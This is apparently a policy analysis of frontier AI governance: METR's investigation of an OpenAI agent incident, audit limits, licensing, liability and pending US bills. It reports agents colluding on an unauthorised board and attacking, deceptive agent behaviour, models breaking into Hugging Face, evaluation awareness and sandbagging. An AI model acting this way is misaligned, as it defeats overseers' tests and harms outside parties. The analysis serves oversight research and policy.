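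The team found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Outsiders could not have learned this much from the public record. But OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period up to July 13. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent another attack. The team also could not test the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had shut it down.

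OpenAI could also remove any unpublished information from the report, and it suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions without the report noting it. A more worrying, indirect influence was METR's awareness that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. METR acknowledged that this affected some of its judgment calls but said it stood by its conclusions.

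This is a conflict of interest even though no money changed hands. The central fund in Gujarat worked partly because plants could not refuse their assigned auditor. An AI investigator that relies on a company's goodwill can lose access no matter how it is paid. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would solve this problem better than any rule about fees.

The investigation also showed how hard the work is becoming. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the three investigators relied heavily on AI models that METR described as "often-unreliable". They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the AI analysis didn't make clear that an agent had plainly acted deceptively. The team found no evidence that this failure was deliberate, but an auditor would be safer using models from a different company.

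### Models that recognize tests

Better access does not help if the tests are unreliable. One serious problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses this problem, called evaluation awareness, in connection with Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of certain real tasks. It recognizes 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests would expect to see:

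1,000 × 10% × 2% = 2 harmful actions

If the model couldn't tell when it was being tested, the auditor would expect 20. The auditor could easily conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is, and more tests of the same kind would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors can make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal workings for signs that it recognizes a test, or study records of how it behaves in real use. The last two methods usually require more access than an ordinary user has, which is another reason to want at least a level 2 audit of the most advanced models.

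Even perfect tests reveal little about very rare failures. If an auditor runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A popular model may handle millions of tasks a day, so even a rate of one in 10,000 could mean hundreds of failures daily. Most would be harmless, but the auditor needs to know how bad the worst ones could be.

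Auditors also lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low", but a reader might take that to mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Brundage and his colleagues acknowledge that there are no detailed, widely accepted criteria yet for auditing frontier AI. For now, auditors are better at finding errors in a company's argument than at estimating the risk themselves. Finding errors is still valuable, as the Anthropic survey showed, but this limitation makes a clean report weaker evidence than a critical one.

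### Finding qualified auditors

The people best able to audit a frontier AI company are often the people it most wants to hire. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because assessing the companies' arguments requires close knowledge of current safety research. Unlike those companies, METR can't offer shares that might soon be worth far more, although it can offer independence.

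Those shares are also a problem for auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in AI companies, often from earlier jobs, and that shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Banning all of these experts from auditing could leave too few auditors. The paper recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, while other team members may own some if they disclose them. A recent employee could advise on a narrow technical question but should not lead the audit.

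Large accounting firms have many people who can check records and interview staff, but few who can test whether a model would help someone make a virus. They would have to rely on specialists for those tests.

The number of specialists would still limit how many audits could be done. METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff. If a level 2 audit needed six of them for four months, METR could complete at most 12 audits a year, and only by giving up all its other research. That might be enough to audit each large American developer once a year, but not to monitor them continuously or investigate several serious incidents at once. The White House's end-of-December 2026 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors will increase demand before many more specialists are available.

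## Binding standards, licensing and liability

No American law specifies how safe a frontier model must be, so the auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026 will have no public safety standard to apply. A binding standard would set a minimum level of safety for every developer. A licensing system would keep a model off the market until the government approved it. Once a model had caused harm, liability would make its developer pay for it.

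### Why information might not be enough

The argument for going beyond disclosure and audits has three premises:

1. Reports and audits produce information about a danger but do not remove it.
2. Information reduces risk only if someone is able and willing to act on it.
3. Customers, investors and courts may act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

If all three are true, somebody needs the power to act before the harm occurs.

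Factories in the Gujarat pollution experiment polluted less once their auditors became honest, but those auditors were measuring compliance with existing legal limits, which the regulator could enforce by cutting off a factory's electricity. The result is therefore consistent with the first premise. An auditor in Illinois will have only the company's own framework and a few disclosure rules to measure against.

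An example shows why the second premise matters. Suppose a developer learns from a perfect audit that its new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, so the delay is worth it. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is only $500 million. A company that cared only about money would release the model on schedule even though it knew the risk.

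Legislators can also have information and do nothing with it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), California senator Schiff cites social media as a case where Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves.

The third premise is much more convincing for catastrophes than for ordinary harms. A hospital that buys an AI model will care whether it leaks patient records. It has less reason to care whether another customer could use the model to grow a virus, and switching to a competitor would not protect its patients from that virus. An investment fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose heavily in a pandemic, but it will rarely hear about a risky release in time to object. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but the company holds most of the evidence a plaintiff would need.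 Customers and courts can learn from the first few cases of an ordinary harm, whereas a catastrophe may happen without any earlier cases.

The coalition letter that ARI published in September 2026 also argues that transparency will fall short without binding federal standards. Two of its complaints support better disclosure instead: that companies have not been open about unreleased models that escaped their control, and that lawmakers have little insight into what the models can do. The better reason for a binding standard is that disclosure would not stop a company from knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

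The argument also relies on the unstated premise that the government would act sooner and more wisely than everyone else. Most opponents of binding rules disagree with this.

### The case against binding rules

The most common objection is that nobody knows the right standard yet. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place would not work, because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. The outdated compute threshold supports his view.

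However, some useful rules do not depend on measuring catastrophic risk. A regulator could require developers to disconnect hacking tests from the internet and have someone outside the team check that they are disconnected. That rule would have addressed the weakness behind Anthropic's break-ins. A limit on how much a model may help a novice with biology is harder to write because experts disagree about what the test results mean. Congress could start with rules on security and containment and add limits on capabilities as the measurements improve.

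Another objection is that waiting for approval would delay useful models. Suppose a new model would bring the public $12 billion more in benefits each year than the model it replaces. A 30-day review would cost about $1 billion in lost benefits. If the review is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, it is justified if it lowers the probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. That seems achievable for a dangerous model, but harmless models would have to wait too. If only one model in 20 were dangerous, the review would have to lower that model's risk by at least two percentage points to justify delaying all 20.

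Delay also helps competitors, because a 30-day wait would use up about a third of closed models' lead over open-weight ones. The government could offset some of this loss by letting hospitals, banks and software companies use a model for defense during the review.

A licensing office might also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. According to CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a $20 million application is a minor expense for a giant company and could keep a start-up out of the market. The office would probably also hire many of its experts from the companies, and some of those experts would hope to return.

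The *Washington Examiner* article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice objected to the audits in the Great American AI Act draft because they could put trade secrets and private records at risk. This objection applies even more strongly to government staff who work inside a company.

Finally, an administration could use licenses to reward its friends and punish its critics. The events of 2026 make this a serious concern, but they also weaken it as an argument against legislation, because the executive branch took models off the market without a licensing law.

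### What the executive branch already does

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on June 2, 2026. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that the order expressly did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

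Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict which technology foreigners may receive. A company that serves customers worldwide through one website cannot easily separate foreign customers from domestic ones, so these controls can take a model off the market for everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on July 1. According to Lawfare, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

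The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. This is a reasonable description from the companies' point of view, because a developer that has watched the government force a rival to withdraw its best models will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request.

The system lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026) describes a letter, sent six days after the decision, in which two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Secretary to disclose the department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria. A license applicant would normally know all of this before applying. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing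 to release information about the testing framework.

A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal could make government control of AI less political than it is now. The statute alone would not guarantee this, because the Commerce Department would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them, and could use them to cut a licensed company off from its market.

The administration has also asked for promises, and in late September six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers independent audits and internal controls. The accord contains four commitments but sets no dates. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

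The dates came on December 3, after a meeting between the companies and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The White House posted the results on X. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the statement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do the following:

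- By December 31, 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
- By January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

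Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Some news reports nonetheless made the auditor deadline sound like an order. The statement, as Reuters quotes it, also doesn't specify whether an auditor should check compliance with the company's own rules or judge whether those rules are good enough. The "minimum internal standards" are also the companies' own, so the accord does not supply the missing public standard.

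The accord still has some value because the promised controls respond directly to the summer's break-ins, and the companies will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

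Some auditors want more rules for their own profession. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The writer has a financial interest in this argument, but Gujarat's experience with cut-price audits supports it.

### What developers have proposed

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill written by Anthropic. This appears to be the draft that David Sacks attacked for covering too many companies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues instead that the bill would require too little of the companies it covers. Both criticisms could be right, since a bill can cover many companies and still require little of them.

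The draft would require outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would. But the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A requirement like this would guarantee that audits took place but do very little to ensure their quality.

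To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from not issuing an order. A judge would presumably hear about that harm anyway, because the department would have to show that the model was dangerous. But listing only the harms of an order could still influence a close decision.

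Hashim also reports that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make it harder than it is today to get an order against a frontier model. Hashim found some improvements in the draft over the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security and ways to deal with escaped models and automated AI research.

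In Anthropic's short public defense, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

Anthropic's experience in June, when the government acted before explaining its criteria to Congress, is a better argument for the draft's court process. A judge who owes the department no deference is good protection against a political decision. Hashim thinks the draft came from that experience, and quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Congress could protect companies without slowing the response to emergencies so much. For example, the Commerce Department could halt a model for 14 days on its own authority and then need a court's approval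 to extend the halt.

Other proposals from inside the industry are more ambitious but less detailed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Hashim and colleagues also report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in December for standards to keep people in control of the future. These statements weaken the claim that all binding rules are hostile to the industry, although a company can support standards in general and still oppose every specific one.

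### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The table compares these three proposals with Anthropic's draft and the two methods the administration already uses.

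| | What triggers a decision | Who examines the model | Who decides | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own promise | An auditor the company hires | The company | Nothing, unless the company agrees |
| Export controls | A Commerce Department decision | Government officials | Commerce Department | Foreign access, which can mean withdrawing the model |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A petition from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court | A model the court considers too dangerous |
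| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | A dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | Any release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned use inside or outside the company | Government evaluators | Commerce Department | An unsafe release, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

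#### Approval before release under the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Licensing differs most clearly from a power to block models when officials have more models than they can examine. Suppose the Commerce Department receives ten models in three months and can examine only six. The other four would have to wait under a licensing law, even if they were harmless, but would go on sale unexamined if the department could only block models. Licensing is therefore safer, but the delays put pressure on officials to approve models they have barely looked at.

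The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a June 2026 policy blueprint, warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI, the government's testing center. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

A license for release would also not have prevented some of the most alarming incidents so far, such as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. In September, Schiff supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted Congress to require them by law. They could spot problems long before release if their job covered training and testing as well as finished models.

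#### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

A draft bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills. The rule on internal use would partly close the gap in the MONITOR Act, but a company could argue that a model in a hacking test is not yet in use, so the final text should cover risky tests explicitly.

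Government evaluators would avoid the main conflict of interest in private audits because they would not depend on a developer for their next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private one built from scratch. Twenty evaluators at each lab would total 100 people, nearly three times the size of the EU's enforcement unit. But the government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's views.

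Unlike the other two bills, the draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", and to keep specified levels of human oversight. CAISI might, for instance, limit how many chips a company could devote to automated AI research, or require a person to approve each large training run. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on chips would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would need an agreed way to measure them, and companies would argue about which index to use.

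More modest proposals would first collect the information needed for such limits. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides co-leads, would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026).

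The SAFE AI Act's largest weakness is its schedule. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. By then, anyone might be able to download an open-weight model as capable as today's best closed ones. Writing standards and hiring evaluators takes time, but Congress could make the duties to isolate dangerous tests and report stolen weights start at once, because they need little preparation.

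The sponsors describe the bill more cautiously. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, which sounds narrower than a general power to block any release that seems too risky. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stressed clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still consulting experts on the text.

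#### Other federal proposals

Senate negotiators have discussed giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, but also overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles in October to guide new legislation and executive action. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a response to catastrophic risks and other AI harms, so her framework has a wider scope than SB 53.

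A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under a ban, officials would not have to decide how safe is safe enough, but they would still have to decide which models were close to superintelligence, and would need many of the same tests as a licensing office.

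Any of these laws would need penalties large enough to influence what companies do. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (October 2025) describes an earlier bill under which the Energy Department would have tested models, and companies could not have deployed a model without taking part in the testing. The fine would have been at least $1 million a day, which the article describes as high enough to affect even the largest companies. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. It could treat the minimum fine as a cost of doing business, unless the government set a much higher fine or could also order it to stop deploying the model.

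### Liability for harm

Liability depends less on officials knowing the right standard in advance. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of escaping and doing $500 million of damage to other companies. If the developer has to pay for that damage, its expected cost is $10 million a year. A $3 million monitoring system that halved the risk would cut that cost by $5 million, so the developer would buy it without a regulator requiring it to.

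Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that American state bills on frontier AI put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability after the fight over SB 1047, which included a duty of reasonable care. The draft SAFE AI Act would reverse this trend by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing the damage.

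Under an ordinary negligence rule, victims would have to prove that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be in the company's test records. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that the model caused the harm. That is simpler for victims and gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require. It would also make developers pay for some accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented, which might discourage useful products.

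The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital's network, the criminal intended the attack and the developer did not. Congress would have to say whose intention counts. A rule that covered only actions nobody intended would leave out most deliberate misuse, including help with biological weapons.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company that could never pay for a trillion-dollar loss has little reason to consider the full amount when deciding how much to spend on safety. Compulsory insurance would help a little. Even a $10 billion policy would cover only 1% of the loss, but the insurer would have good reason to inspect the company before selling the policy, because its own money would be at stake. A binding standard or a power to halt models is still necessary for harms that nobody could pay for.

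Lawmakers also tend to leave the details of liability until last. The June blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed supports liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for companies that follow the rules, but only as a general principle. The institute considers liability the hardest part to define, and the part that would give a developer's other duties real consequences.

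Liability gives a company another reason not to look for problems, since its test results could become evidence against it. Government evaluators inside the company would limit this problem by running their own tests, whether or not the company wanted to know the results.
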